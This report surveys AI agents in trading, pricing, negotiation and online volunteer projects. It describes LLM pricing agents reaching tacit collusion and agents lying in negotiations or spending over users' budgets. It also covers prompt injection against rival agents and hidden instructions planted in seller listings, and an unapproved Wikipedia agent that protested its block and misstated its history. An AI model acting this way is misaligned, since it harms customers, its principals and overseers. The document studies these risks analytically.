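Slowing trading programs down may not be enough to put people on equal terms with them. Das, Hanson and colleagues (2001), in *Agent-human interactions in the continuous double auction*, ran the first laboratory markets in which people traded with programs. They put equal numbers of each in every market and made the programs pause between actions, for about five seconds in the slowest version, so that people had a chance to trade.

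*Studies of interactions between human traders and algorithmic trading systems* (De Luca, Szostek and colleagues, 2011) reports that the programs outperformed people in all six experiments. On average, people earned 87.6% of what they would have made if every trade had taken place at the equilibrium price, where supply matches demand, while the programs earned 102.6%. Prices also stayed well away from equilibrium, although they had settled there in earlier markets with only people or only programs. Six experiments is a small sample, but De Luca and Cliff replicated the programs' advantage a decade later.

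Markets that include trading programs may work better when people know about the programs. De Luca and colleagues describe 18 sessions by Grossklags and Schmidt, some with only people and some that also had simple trading programs. The mixed markets worked better when people knew about the programs, and worse than all-human markets when they didn't. Disclosure reduces cooperation in many games, but there is less cooperation to lose in a market because traders aren't trying to be generous.

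*Bubbles in hybrid markets* (Farjam and Kirchkamp, 2018) found that people traded differently when they were told an algorithm might be in the market. In each group, six people traded an asset for 15 rounds. The asset paid an average of 24 units a round, so it was worth 360 units at the start and 24 less after each round. Everyone had a table of these values, but people in such markets usually still push the price far above the true value before it crashes. The researchers told some groups that all the traders were human and others that an algorithm might be present. In the groups they compared, everyone was in fact human.

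Price bubbles were clearly smaller in the groups that thought they might be trading with an algorithm. Farjam and Kirchkamp suggest that these participants expected an algorithm to trade more rationally, or that they found the market less exciting. The comparison covered only 12 markets of each kind, and all the participants were men. But Angerer, Neugebauer and Shachat (2023) later found that announcing the possible presence of robots didn't bring prices closer to true values.

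Letting people run their own robots did not shrink bubbles either. In the University of Melbourne's *Human-robot interaction in financial markets*, participants could start, stop and replace robots while also trading by hand, yet bubbles were as large and frequent as in markets with only manual trading. The early rounds also had sudden crashes and price surges, which never happened in the manual markets.

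### High prices without an agreement

A faulty trading algorithm often costs its owner money, as Knight found. Pricing software can harm customers through higher prices even when it works as its owner intended. Competing sellers would all like to charge more, but each is tempted to undercut the others. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a simulated market with four sellers to show how strong that temptation is.

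| Prices | Profit of the seller that cuts its price | Profit of each rival |
|---|---|---|
| All four charge 2.05, the best price for them as a group | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| One cuts to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| All four charge 1.33, the competitive price | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The price cut earns the seller an extra 0.14 once. If the rivals respond by dropping to the competitive price, the seller then loses 0.12 in each later period, so a two-period price war is enough to make the cut unprofitable. A seller that expects this response will keep its price high, even if the sellers never talk to one another.

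Software can learn to do this by trial and error. Lee recounts how Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) set simple learning programs to compete in a similar market with two sellers. Learning only from their own past results, the programs came to charge more than the competitive price. If one cut its price, the other punished it, and both later returned to the high price.

Economists disagree about how often this happens. In some simulations, prices may stay high only because the programs stopped experimenting before discovering that a lower price would earn more. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) paired seven standard learning programs in a harsher market, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings had competitive prices. But when both programs learned only from their own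 profits, they typically took about 600,000 periods to reach those prices, which is 68 years at one price change an hour.

In parts of Germany with two competing petrol stations, Assad and colleagues (2024) found that profit margins rose after both stations adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. If the software had raised margins only by predicting demand better, a single adopter should have gained too. The researchers had to infer from price patterns which stations used the software, so they may have misclassified some.

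### Sellers that run on language models

Language models reach high prices much faster than the older programs. Lee describes an experiment by Fish and colleagues in which agents running on GPT-4 did so within a few dozen periods. Their only goal was long-run profit, and their written plans showed concern about price wars. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* found tacit collusion, meaning high prices without any agreement, even in a small model with 7 billion parameters, although the sellers started near the competitive price.

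Lee then compared cheap models from four companies in the four-seller market, with 20 runs of 200 periods for each combination. When all four sellers used Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly could have made, compared with 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. GPT sellers captured none, but customers didn't benefit, because prices drifted above even the monopoly level. All the models had their reasoning turned off or down, so more capable versions may behave differently.

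Mixing the models did not reliably lower prices. Only the market with one seller of each kind was significantly less collusive than the average market of identical sellers. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found larger effects from other differences between sellers. They used agents based on DeepSeek-R1 and made some "patient" by instructing them to maximize profit over a long period.

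| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two patient agents, one running on a smaller model | 21% |
| One patient agent and one that seeks immediate profit | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's prices | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Adding a third seller made the problem worse, though adding a fifth nearly eliminated it. A competition authority therefore can't assume that one more seller will always bring prices down.

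How a company sets up its pricing agent also affects prices. Bichler and colleagues found that agents kept prices high when they saw the full history of rivals' prices and chose a new price every period. Prices moved towards the competitive level when the agents competing with each other saw only summaries of their own profits and revised their pricing less often. An inspector who checks only an agent's instructions and model could therefore miss the cause of high prices.

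Telling agents not to collude has had mixed results. Keppo and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini responded to such an instruction. But in *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) tested agents that choose how much to sell instead of what to charge, and found that outside enforcement reduced collusion while a written ban did not.

### Why competition law misses this

Competition law generally prohibits sellers from keeping prices high together only if they have an agreement. Two petrol-station owners who watch each other's signs but never speak don't have one, even if both keep their prices high. Courts tolerate this partly because they can hardly order a seller to ignore its rivals. This did limited harm while people set the prices, because people struggle to keep prices high together when there are more than a few sellers. Software that checks every rival's price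 each minute may not have that difficulty. Keppo and colleagues quote a senior US Justice Department official's warning of "fully automated cartels operating without any human involvement".

Deciding whom to punish is difficult too. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini sellers opened with the highest prices, but Claude and DeepSeek sellers charged slightly less and made more money. A law that penalized whoever raised prices first would spare the sellers that gained most.

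The Justice Department has had more success where one company's software links competitors. It sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, over data sharing among those landlords. The experiments by Keppo and colleagues support this approach, because prices rose much less when one seller had less data about the other.

California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It also prohibits coercing another business into adopting a price that such an algorithm recommends. The definition covers any method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices, even if that data is public. The law also makes cases easier to start, because a complaint only has to make an illegal agreement plausible and need not include facts that tend to rule out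 independent decisions.

New York passed a narrower law in 2025 that applies only to rented homes. It bars landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents based on recommendations from software that combines data from several landlords.

Neither law clearly applies to two shoe shops whose separate agents read each other's public prices and learn not to undercut them. If both agents run on the same model, California's definition might cover them, but someone would still have to prove an agreement or coercion.

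*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues for certifying agents before they make market decisions. Pricing agents would then face tests similar to those that trading algorithms already face. A certifier could run an agent against copies of itself and see where prices settle. It would also need to test the agent against other models, because Lee's mixed markets often behaved differently from markets of identical sellers.

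### AI models as traders

European regulators have so far fitted AI traders into the existing rules. ESMA notes that neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI, but it expects a firm to be able to explain how AI affects its algorithms' decisions, and it treats retraining a model as a reason to consider testing it again. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large change that nobody has tested. A firm that buys its algorithm from another company remains fully responsible for it. The EU's AI Act doesn't currently class AI trading as high-risk, though the list of high-risk uses is reviewed every year.

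These duties will be awkward for a bank that rents a language model from its developer. The developer may update the model at any time, and the bank would then probably have to repeat its tests or insist on keeping the old version. The bank also can't rely on the model's explanation of a trade because, as Lee points out, a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision.

Ordinary investors who let an agent buy shares for them have no duty to test it, because RTS 6 applies only to investment firms. If the agent misreads an instruction and orders 10,000 shares instead of 10, the broker's limits may be the only thing that stops the order. In the US, those limits apply whether the customer or the agent entered the order.

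## Bargaining and contracts between people and AI agents

People haggle over houses, salaries and supply contracts, and software now does some of the haggling for them. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson et al., 2025) reports that Walmart began using an automated platform in 2022 to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could not have handled one by one. An agent may get a better or worse deal than its principal would have, and the law usually holds the principal to it either way.

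### How patience, information and skill divide a gain

Suppose a seller will take no less than 60 for a bicycle and a buyer will pay no more than 100. Any price in between leaves both better off, and the 40 between their limits is the gain they have to divide. A price of 80 gives each of them 20, while a price of 95 gives the seller 35 and the buyer 5.

Patience matters because delay costs something. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein worked out what happens when two sides take turns making offers and each knows how much the other loses by waiting. Whoever goes first should offer just enough that the other side gains nothing by refusing and making its own offer a round later. Let s be the fraction of a deal's value that the seller still gets after one more round, and b the same fraction for the buyer. A seller who makes the first offer then gets this share of the gain:

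(1 − b) / (1 − sb)

| Cost to the seller of one more round | Cost to the buyer of one more round | Seller's part of the 40 | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 21.1 | 81.1 |
| 1% | 10% | 36.7 | 96.7 |
| 10% | 1% | 3.7 | 63.7 |
| 1% | 1% | 20.1 | 80.1 |

An agent can save its principal an evening of haggling, but it can't change the fact that a buyer needs the bicycle by Friday. If both sides use agents and delay does about equally little harm to each, the price returns to roughly 80.

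A seller who knows that a buyer would pay up to 100 can ask for 99 and refuse to move. Suppose instead that the seller doesn't know the buyer's limit, can name only one price, and has a cost of 60. Half of all buyers would pay up to 100 and the other half up to 70. Asking 100 earns the seller 40 half the time, an average of 20, while asking 70 always earns 10. The seller therefore asks 100 and loses every buyer with a limit of 70, although both sides would have gained from a sale at 65. Secrecy protects the buyer's share but prevents some good deals. An agent can keep a limit secret more reliably than a nervous person, but it can also reveal it to anyone who asks.

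Most of the rest of bargaining is a matter of skill, such as choosing a first offer, guessing the other side's limit and knowing when to stop. For these, the principal depends on the model and on the instructions the model receives.

### People who bargain with a model

Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, had students negotiate with OpenAI's GPT-5 at the end of a business-school course on negotiation. In one exercise, each student sold a property to the model, negotiating only the price. Across the 68 sessions in the main analysis, students got 39.7% of the gain on average and GPT-5 got 60.3%. For the bicycle, that split would mean a price of about 76. Some of the gap could come from the roles, because the students were always the sellers and no students played this exercise against each other.

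The students did better in a negotiation over a job offer with several terms, where each side could concede on the terms it cared about less. They had just been coached on this kind of bargaining, and the researchers assigned the roles at random. In 40 sessions the students got 53.8% of the gain, a lead that could be due to chance. A trained person can therefore do about as well as GPT-5 in some negotiations, but most car buyers have never taken a negotiation course.

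Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, describe the evidence as mixed on whether people bargain differently with machines than with other people. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, found that people offered more to another person than to an AI agent. People were also more willing to accept an unfair offer from the AI when its earnings might go to a human. An earlier experiment by Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues, in *Ultimatum Bargaining*, found that people mostly treated human and algorithmic opponents alike.

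The largest of these experiments, reported in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), put 2,234 people into groups of three to divide 12 points a round. Any two players could make a deal and leave the third with nothing. Each player saw the other two labelled as human or AI, although everyone was human. In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned about 73p a round and those labelled human 88p, a gap of about 18%.

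Most of this gap came from the worse terms that players labelled AI got in the deals they joined. They earned less even when all three players agreed. Exclusion explains less of the gap, since they took part in 83.5% of final deals, compared with 88.2% for the other players.

Telling players that the AI was acting for a human barely narrowed the gap, which was 16p when the instructions described an independent agent and 15p when they described a delegate, though the data don't quite rule out a modest effect. This seems to conflict with Fu and colleagues' result, but both can be right, because knowing that a person will get the money may make people less inclined to reject a low offer without making their own offers more generous. The experiments on delegation to ChatGPT fit this explanation, since people offered less to a player who used ChatGPT even though that player kept the winnings.

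### Strong and weak agents

Contests between agents show how much the model and its instructions affect results, but not how well a person would do against an agent. Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. Every agent used the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so any difference in results came from the instructions. The agents carried out about 120,000 negotiations over furniture, a lease and a job. The published version of the study covers more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan.

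Agents instructed to be warm reached more deals but got less from each one, while agents instructed to be dominant got more when they reached a deal. The overall winner focused on preparation, working out its goals, its walk-away price and the other side's likely priorities before it made an offer. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations, and the agents on the other side rated it among the most pleasant to deal with.

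Another entry, Inject+Voss, used prompt injection to make opposing agents reveal their positions, then pressed them whenever they offered less than those positions allowed. It claimed more for itself than any other entry, but its opponents' ratings put it in the bottom 4%. A human negotiator would be unlikely to fall for a hidden command, so this tactic gives an advantage only over other agents.

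In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) varied the model instead. Their agents haggled over the prices of real products, from phones to houses. The researchers gave the buyer's agent its user's budget and the seller's agent the wholesale cost. They first paired two copies of DeepSeek-R1, then replaced one with a weaker model.

The average price rose by 1% to 2% when the buyer was weaker and fell by 7% to 14% when the seller was weaker. The paper describes the larger figure as lost earnings, and Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* calls it lost profit, but it measures the change in average price. The percentage loss of profit could be much larger. A shop that buys an item for 80 and sells it for 100 loses 70% of its profit if the price drops by 14%. These averages come from only 39 negotiations that every pairing completed, and houses dominate the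 averages, so they are of little use for estimating what a weak agent would cost someone buying shoes.

Some agents also broke their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, agreed to a price over the user's budget in 11.8% of cases, while the stronger models did so in less than 3%. The researchers had deliberately set some budgets below the seller's cost, so that the agent should have refused to buy. In an example from Stanford HAI, a user with a $500 budget for a phone ended up with a $900 one.

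More recent work mostly finds that better models bargain better. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between buyers and sellers in a supply chain. They varied how patient the agents were and gave buyers private information about demand. The agents agreed 98.9% of the time, and how much value they created depended on the model's capability. But *LLM Rationalis?* compared four models with people and found that better models did not bargain better. Its models stayed near one end of the range of possible deals whatever their bargaining position. The results may differ because the tasks test different skills, with one rewarding creating value with a willing partner and the other adapting to a strong opponent.

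### Whether people notice a weak agent

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested unequal agents by having them trade people's real belongings. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to sell and buy, and each got $100. Their agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on Slack, the company's messaging system, without checking with anyone. In the version whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later met to swap the goods.

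The company also ran three more versions for comparison. In two of the four versions, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences were large, since the median price was $12. One folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was.

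The employees then rated the results without knowing which model had represented them. They scored the fairness of Opus and Haiku deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 preferred the Haiku results.

Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. The fairness scores support this, but the rankings are weaker evidence. At least 20 of the 28 people would have had to prefer Opus to make chance an unlikely explanation, so a modest tendency to notice could have gone undetected. People were also judging whole bundles of goods, in which getting the right snowboard may matter more than saving a few dollars. Noticing would be even harder outside an experiment, because customers don't see what a better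 agent would have paid.

Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference in Project Deal, where the employees mostly asked their agents to take a certain tone. Instructions determined the results in the competition, where every agent used the same model and entrants spent days testing detailed strategies. Telling a cheap agent to "be tough" probably won't make up for a better model on the other side.

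### Markets where the first offer wins

AI agents can get worse results for customers when they have more businesses to choose from. *Magentic Marketplace*, a study by Microsoft researchers (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), simulated a market in which agents represented up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. It found that the best models came close to the ideal result when a search tool gave them the three most suitable businesses. With 100 search results instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

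Every model also chose the first offer it received 60% to 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a 10 to 30 times advantage, although for GPT-4.1 in one setting it was only 4.5 times. A business in such a market gains more from replying faster than from lowering its price. A plumber who answers messages by hand between jobs would nearly always reply too late.

The market's operator could fix this by holding all offers for a few minutes and presenting them together, much like a batch auction on an exchange. Newer models may also be more likely to wait. Dishonest sellers are a separate problem. Several models, including GPT-4o, paid businesses that put fake awards or hidden instructions in their descriptions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tricks.

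### Saying that an agent is an agent

Europe's disclosure rules already cover agents that negotiate with people. In bargaining, disclosing that an agent is an AI costs its principal money. In the experiment by Godazgar and colleagues, groups in which everyone carried the AI label earned 77p a round, nearly as much as the 81p earned by all-human groups. The label therefore seems to shift money between players more than it reduces the total, and the cost should shrink as more people bargain through agents. Until then, if some operators ignore a disclosure rule, customers of the operators who obey it will be at a disadvantage.

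People have good reasons to want to know whether they are bargaining with an AI agent. They can't expect to tire an agent out, and they may want to check how much authority it has before conceding anything. They may also want an agent of their own.

### Bluffing and invented facts

People expect some bluffing in negotiations. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to make false statements of material fact, but a statement about what price a client would accept doesn't ordinarily count as one. A lawyer can usually say "my client won't go below 80" when the client would take 60. But if the lawyer invents a rival bid of 90, US courts can treat it as fraud.

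Zhu, Cui and colleagues had a separate model judge how often AI agents lied when negotiating with each other. The rate was about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 11% for Grok 4. Agents tended to lie more when price was the only issue, probably because claims about costs and other buyers are hard to check. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 23% in negotiations with several terms and 50% in those over price alone.

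Going from never lying to always lying was associated with surprisingly little extra gain, only about 3 percentage points, or 1.3 of the 40 in the bicycle example. This is a correlation, and the judge may have misread some bluffs, but it suggests that an honest agent wouldn't cost its principal much.

An agent can protect its limit in a negotiation by declining to reveal it, so it doesn't need to lie. This weakens the argument that agents should be allowed to bluff about their limits because people are, and because an agent that had to answer truthfully would lose to anyone who asked. The ban on inventing facts should apply to agents as it does to people, and it may be easier to enforce against agents because they leave a complete transcript. Operators can't assume that an agent will invent facts only when told to. In Project Deal, an agent arranging a day out with a colleague's dog apologised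 for a slow reply and blamed a house move that it had made up. That lie harmed nobody, but an agent with the same habit could also invent a rival bidder.

### Keeping the principal's limit secret

A human broker has a legal duty to keep a client's limit confidential. Software has no legal duties, so the client has to rely on the operator and on how the operator built the agent. So far, agents have a poor record of keeping limits confidential. In Project Deal, one agent advertising for a bicycle announced that it had "up to $100" to spend. Zhu, Sun and colleagues told buyers' agents not to reveal their budgets unless necessary, but many did so when the seller asked. Some then paid more than the list price because the seller had raised its offer to match the budget.

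Even an agent that doesn't reveal its budget may bargain less hard when it has more to spend. In the same experiments, agents with the largest budgets got clearly smaller discounts than those with small budgets. A user can give the agent a limit below the real one, but may then lose some worthwhile deals.

A more reliable method is to withhold the price limit from the language model, since a model can't reveal a limit it never received. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) describes a freight negotiation system in which fixed rules compute every price and the model only writes the messages.

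### Contracts that no person reviewed

Contract law traditionally requires two parties to agree, which is hard to show if their agents settled the terms without either party's involvement. In the US, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, addresses this by providing that two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed the terms. It defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without a person reviewing each action, so it covers both a website that sells goods and an agent that negotiates.

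The Act lets people undo some mistaken orders. If someone buying from an automated shop types 100 instead of 10, and the shop gave them no chance to catch the error, they can undo the order by reporting the error promptly and giving up the goods. This protection covers only mistakes that individuals make themselves, so a shopper who delegates the purchase to an AI agent may lose it if the agent makes the mistake.

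The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* is a text that countries can copy into their own law. UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on international trade law, adopted it in July 2024 to cover contracts made with AI as well as simpler programs (UN Information Service, 2024). It has no force in a country until that country enacts it.

Under Article 7, the parties can agree on whom to attribute an automated action to. If they haven't, the law attributes it to the person who used the system for that purpose, and a surprising result alone doesn't change this. Under Article 8, however, the other party can't rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it.

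Under these rules, the user whose agent spent $900 despite a $500 limit probably has to pay. The phone normally cost about $1,000, so the seller had no reason to suspect a mistake. If the agent had agreed to $9,000, the seller should have known something was wrong. A signed delegation could also change the result, because a seller who had seen the $500 limit could hardly claim to have relied on the agent's agreement to pay more.

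### The programmer's knowledge in Quoine v B2C2

Singapore's courts had to decide a dispute over trades between two programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut off the outside prices that its platform depended on. B2C2's program had too little data to set a price, so it used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, which its programmer had included as a precaution. That was about 250 times the market rate. Meanwhile, Quoine's platform was forcing some customers to buy ether at the best price on offer, and the only offers were B2C2's. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

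Courts can cancel a contract if one side made a serious mistake about its terms and the other side knew and took advantage. A program doesn't know things in this sense, so in 2020 the majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at the programmer's state of mind, from when he wrote the program up to the trade. It asked whether he had known that only someone making a mistake would accept such a price, and had meant to profit from it. It found that he had not, so the contracts stood. The majority also thought that Quoine's customers had been wrong about how the platform worked, not about a term of the contract.

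The approach suits B2C2's program because the program was deterministic. It did only what the programmer had written, and he could explain in court why he had chosen 10. The approach would also suit the freight system, because someone wrote the rules that set the prices.

A test based on what the programmer was thinking works badly for an agent that learned to bargain from data. Nobody chose its price, and several people could count as the programmer: the developer who trained the model, the operator who wrote its instructions, or the principal who set the limit. Probably none of them thought about the trade in question. A UNCITRAL working paper similarly observed that it may be hard to trace an AI system's actions to any party's will.

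If courts required proof that a programmer knew of the mistake, they would almost never find it, and nearly every mistaken contract would stand. Suppose a seller's agent drops a zero and offers a $900 bicycle for $90. A person who noticed the error and rushed to accept could lose the bargain, but a person whose agent did the same would keep it because no human had noticed the error. A court could treat the agent's written reasoning, such as "this looks like a typo", as evidence of knowledge. But such reasoning can be misleading, and operators would have an incentive not to keep it.

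The dissenting judge in Quoine, Jonathan Mance, proposed a test that works better for AI agents. He asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought, and considered it obvious that a price 250 times the market rate was an error. Article 8 of the model law similarly lets a court decide what a party should have known without finding that the software has a mind. The drawback is uncertainty, because a seller that regrets a low price will be tempted to call it a mistake, and courts will have to decide how far from normal a price must be to count as one. The ordinary effects of using a weak agent, such as a price of 76 instead of 80, should never qualify.

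Companies that deal with each other regularly can settle this in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) proposes suitable clauses. It is a working draft from a project of the European Law Institute, a body that drafts model rules, and the institute has not yet approved it. Two firms might agree, for instance, that a person must approve any price more than 20% away from the last one. A shopper whose agent finds an unfamiliar shop has no such agreement and depends on the law's default rules.

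## Rules for AI agents in online forums and volunteer projects

Wikipedia's editors, Reddit's moderators and many open-source software maintainers are volunteers, and AI agents can generate material much faster than these volunteers can check it. Wikipedia requires approval for each task a bot does and bans most AI-written article text. Reddit labels automated accounts, and some open-source projects require a person who understands the code to take responsibility for it.

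### Cheap to write, slow to check

Suppose ten volunteers each give a software project three hours a week, and checking a contribution takes half an hour. They can check 60 a week. If 40 people send in one contribution each, they all get an answer. If agents then send in another 200, the volunteers can check only a quarter of the total. Unless they can tell which contributions came from people, about 30 of the 40 human contributors will get no answer, even if all the agents' work is good.

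Volunteers can't save much time by skimming, because AI-written text usually looks fine. Wikipedia editors have complained of AI-written articles full of false statements and invented references, which reviewers can find only by checking the sources. Princeton researchers found signs of AI use in about 5% of 3,000 English Wikipedia articles created in August 2024.

A year later, Wikipedia editors gave administrators the power to delete some AI-generated articles immediately, without the discussion that can keep a bad article online for a week. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* quotes the reasoning that editors must be able to delete bogus content as quickly as others can generate it.

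Software does some of the checking. The bot ClueBot NG has used machine learning to fight vandalism on Wikipedia since 2010. Since September 2026, the English site's visual editor has also warned people who paste in text that carries a chatbot's metadata. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that trains new editors, runs its participants' edits through an AI detector. According to its *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), the group treats a positive result as a reason to look more closely, not as proof. These tools help reviewers decide what to read first, but someone still has to check whether an edit's sources support its text.

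### Wikipedia's approval for each task

English Wikipedia has allowed bots since 2002, when one of the first turned census data into short articles about American towns. Wikipedia's bot policy, in a version from May 2024, sets out how an operator gets permission:

1. The operator files a public request that states precisely what the bot will do. Operators should be editors in good standing with experience of that kind of work.
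2. Other editors comment, and the Bot Approvals Group, a panel of technically skilled volunteers, usually allows a short trial.
3. The operator reviews the bot's edits during the trial and repairs any mistakes.
4. If the group approves the task, the bot's account gets a flag that hides its edits from the standard list of recent changes.
5. The operator usually has to apply again before giving the bot a completely new task.

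A bot's account must make clear that it is automated and who operates it. The operator is responsible for everything the bot does and must repair any damage. Any administrator can block a bot that runs without approval, even if its edits are good. One editor compares approval to a driving licence, which even good drivers need.

The policy sets these requirements because bots can edit much faster than people, each of their edits gets less scrutiny, and a faulty bot can do a lot of damage. The policy also bars unsupervised bots from most work that needs judgement, including correcting spelling.

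### The ban on AI-written articles

In November 2025, English Wikipedia adopted a guideline against using language models to write new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison 2025). On 20 March 2026, Wikipedia replaced it with a much broader rule. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports that the new rule prohibits using language models "to generate or rewrite article content", with two exceptions. Editors may use a model to suggest improvements to their own writing if the model adds no content, and to translate articles into English if they know the other language well enough to check the result.

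*Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) describes overwhelming support among more than 40 editors, which is consistent with the 40 to 2 vote reported by Quartz. Earlier proposals had divided the community. *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026) quotes the new rule's proposer, Ilyas Lebleu, who saw "holdouts of cautious optimism turning to genuine worry".

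The rule depends on how the text was produced, so it applies equally to an agent and to a person who pastes in a chatbot's answer. But reviewers can rarely be sure how a text was produced, and some people naturally write like a chatbot. Quartz notes that, under the guideline, reviewers should therefore not act on style alone but also consider the editor's record and whether the text meets Wikipedia's content rules.

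Each language edition of Wikipedia makes its own rules. German Wikipedia voted 208 to 108 to ban AI-generated content, including on discussion pages, according to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). The rule for discussion pages matters more for agents than for people using chatbots, because agents can keep arguing with editors for as long as anyone replies.

### The agent that complained about its block

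In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia articles on AI safety and forecasting and created several new articles. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes one of the new articles as a competent summary that could pass a casual review but not an expert one. Volunteers recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. The account soon replied that it was an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude and added a notice to its user page. Lebleu blocked it as an unapproved bot, two weeks before the broader ban.

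The agent's operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of a financial software firm. He thought Wikipedia lacked important material that the agent could add. ForkLog's *AI Agent Protests Wikipedia Ban* (2026) reports that he told the agent to contribute wherever it found something interesting. After a few edits he stopped watching closely, although he found some of the articles odd.

Less than a week after the block, an editor asked what the agent was for. Blocked accounts can usually still edit their own talk page, and the agent used its page to answer at length. It also volunteered the full name of the person it said was its operator. Wikipedia forbids revealing another user's identity, but it was unclear whether anyone had broken that rule when software named its own operator, or who would be at fault if the name was false.

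Another editor then tried to make the agent stop responding. A similar attempt had worked before, but this one failed, and an editor later found signs that the operator had changed the agent's code in between. The agent posted a complaint citing Wikipedia's rules on civility, harassment and personal attacks. It objected to the attempt to stop it, to questions about its operator and to an editor who had called it a "clanker", an insult for robots. It also asked uninvolved editors to take the complaint to a noticeboard that it couldn't use. Instead, it lost access to its talk page.

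The agent continued on its own blog, where it accepted that the block was fair but wrote that it "got interrogated about whether I was real enough" to have chosen its topics, according to 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026) reports that Jacobs admitted he "might have suggested" it write about the experience, so the protest may have been partly his idea. The agent's account of events is also unreliable. It claimed to have been editing for weeks before anyone objected, but The Wikipedian dates its first edits to the week volunteers flagged it.

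### The assumption that automation is fast

The bot policy already covered TomWikiAssist, which made edits that no person had approved. But the rules were written for bots that edit quickly and in bulk. The Wikipedian reports that this agent kept to a human pace and volume, although the agent wrote that it had been "editing at scale". A limit of 20 edits a minute won't catch an agent that edits at a human pace. Volunteers caught this one by its writing style, which a better model or a different instruction could change.

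The agent would also have had trouble getting approval. "Write about whatever seems interesting" isn't a precise task, and a short trial on one topic would be little evidence of how the agent would handle the next. Under the policy, operators also shouldn't answer messages through the bot's account. TomWikiAssist answered for itself, so editors spent days arguing with software instead of with the person who could change it.

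On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had edited a range of articles and ignored warnings. It stopped editing without confessing or complaining, and Wikipedia blocked the account.

### Reddit's labels

Reddit introduced labels for permitted bots in March 2026 but lets each forum choose its own rules, and it doesn't require approval for each task. A football forum could allow an agent that posts scores, while a support group for bereaved parents could ban all agents.

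Reddit's checks on suspicious accounts have some of the same weakness as Wikipedia's rules, because one trigger is very fast posting. The University of Zurich's AI accounts delayed their replies, so a speed check would probably have missed them. Even if Reddit had challenged the accounts, the researchers could have passed the check themselves.

Reddit can't count the bots it misses, so it is hard to measure how much the policy has reduced hidden automation. Reddit could estimate this better by running a known number of test agents, with the consent of a forum's moderators, and counting how many its system challenged.

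### Matplotlib and the tasks kept for beginners

In February 2026, an AI agent submitted a pull request, or proposed code change, to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. A maintainer has to review each pull request before it becomes part of the software. Scott Shambaugh, one of matplotlib's volunteer maintainers, rejected this one. The project requires every contribution to have a person behind it who understands the code, and it had reserved this easy task for newcomers.

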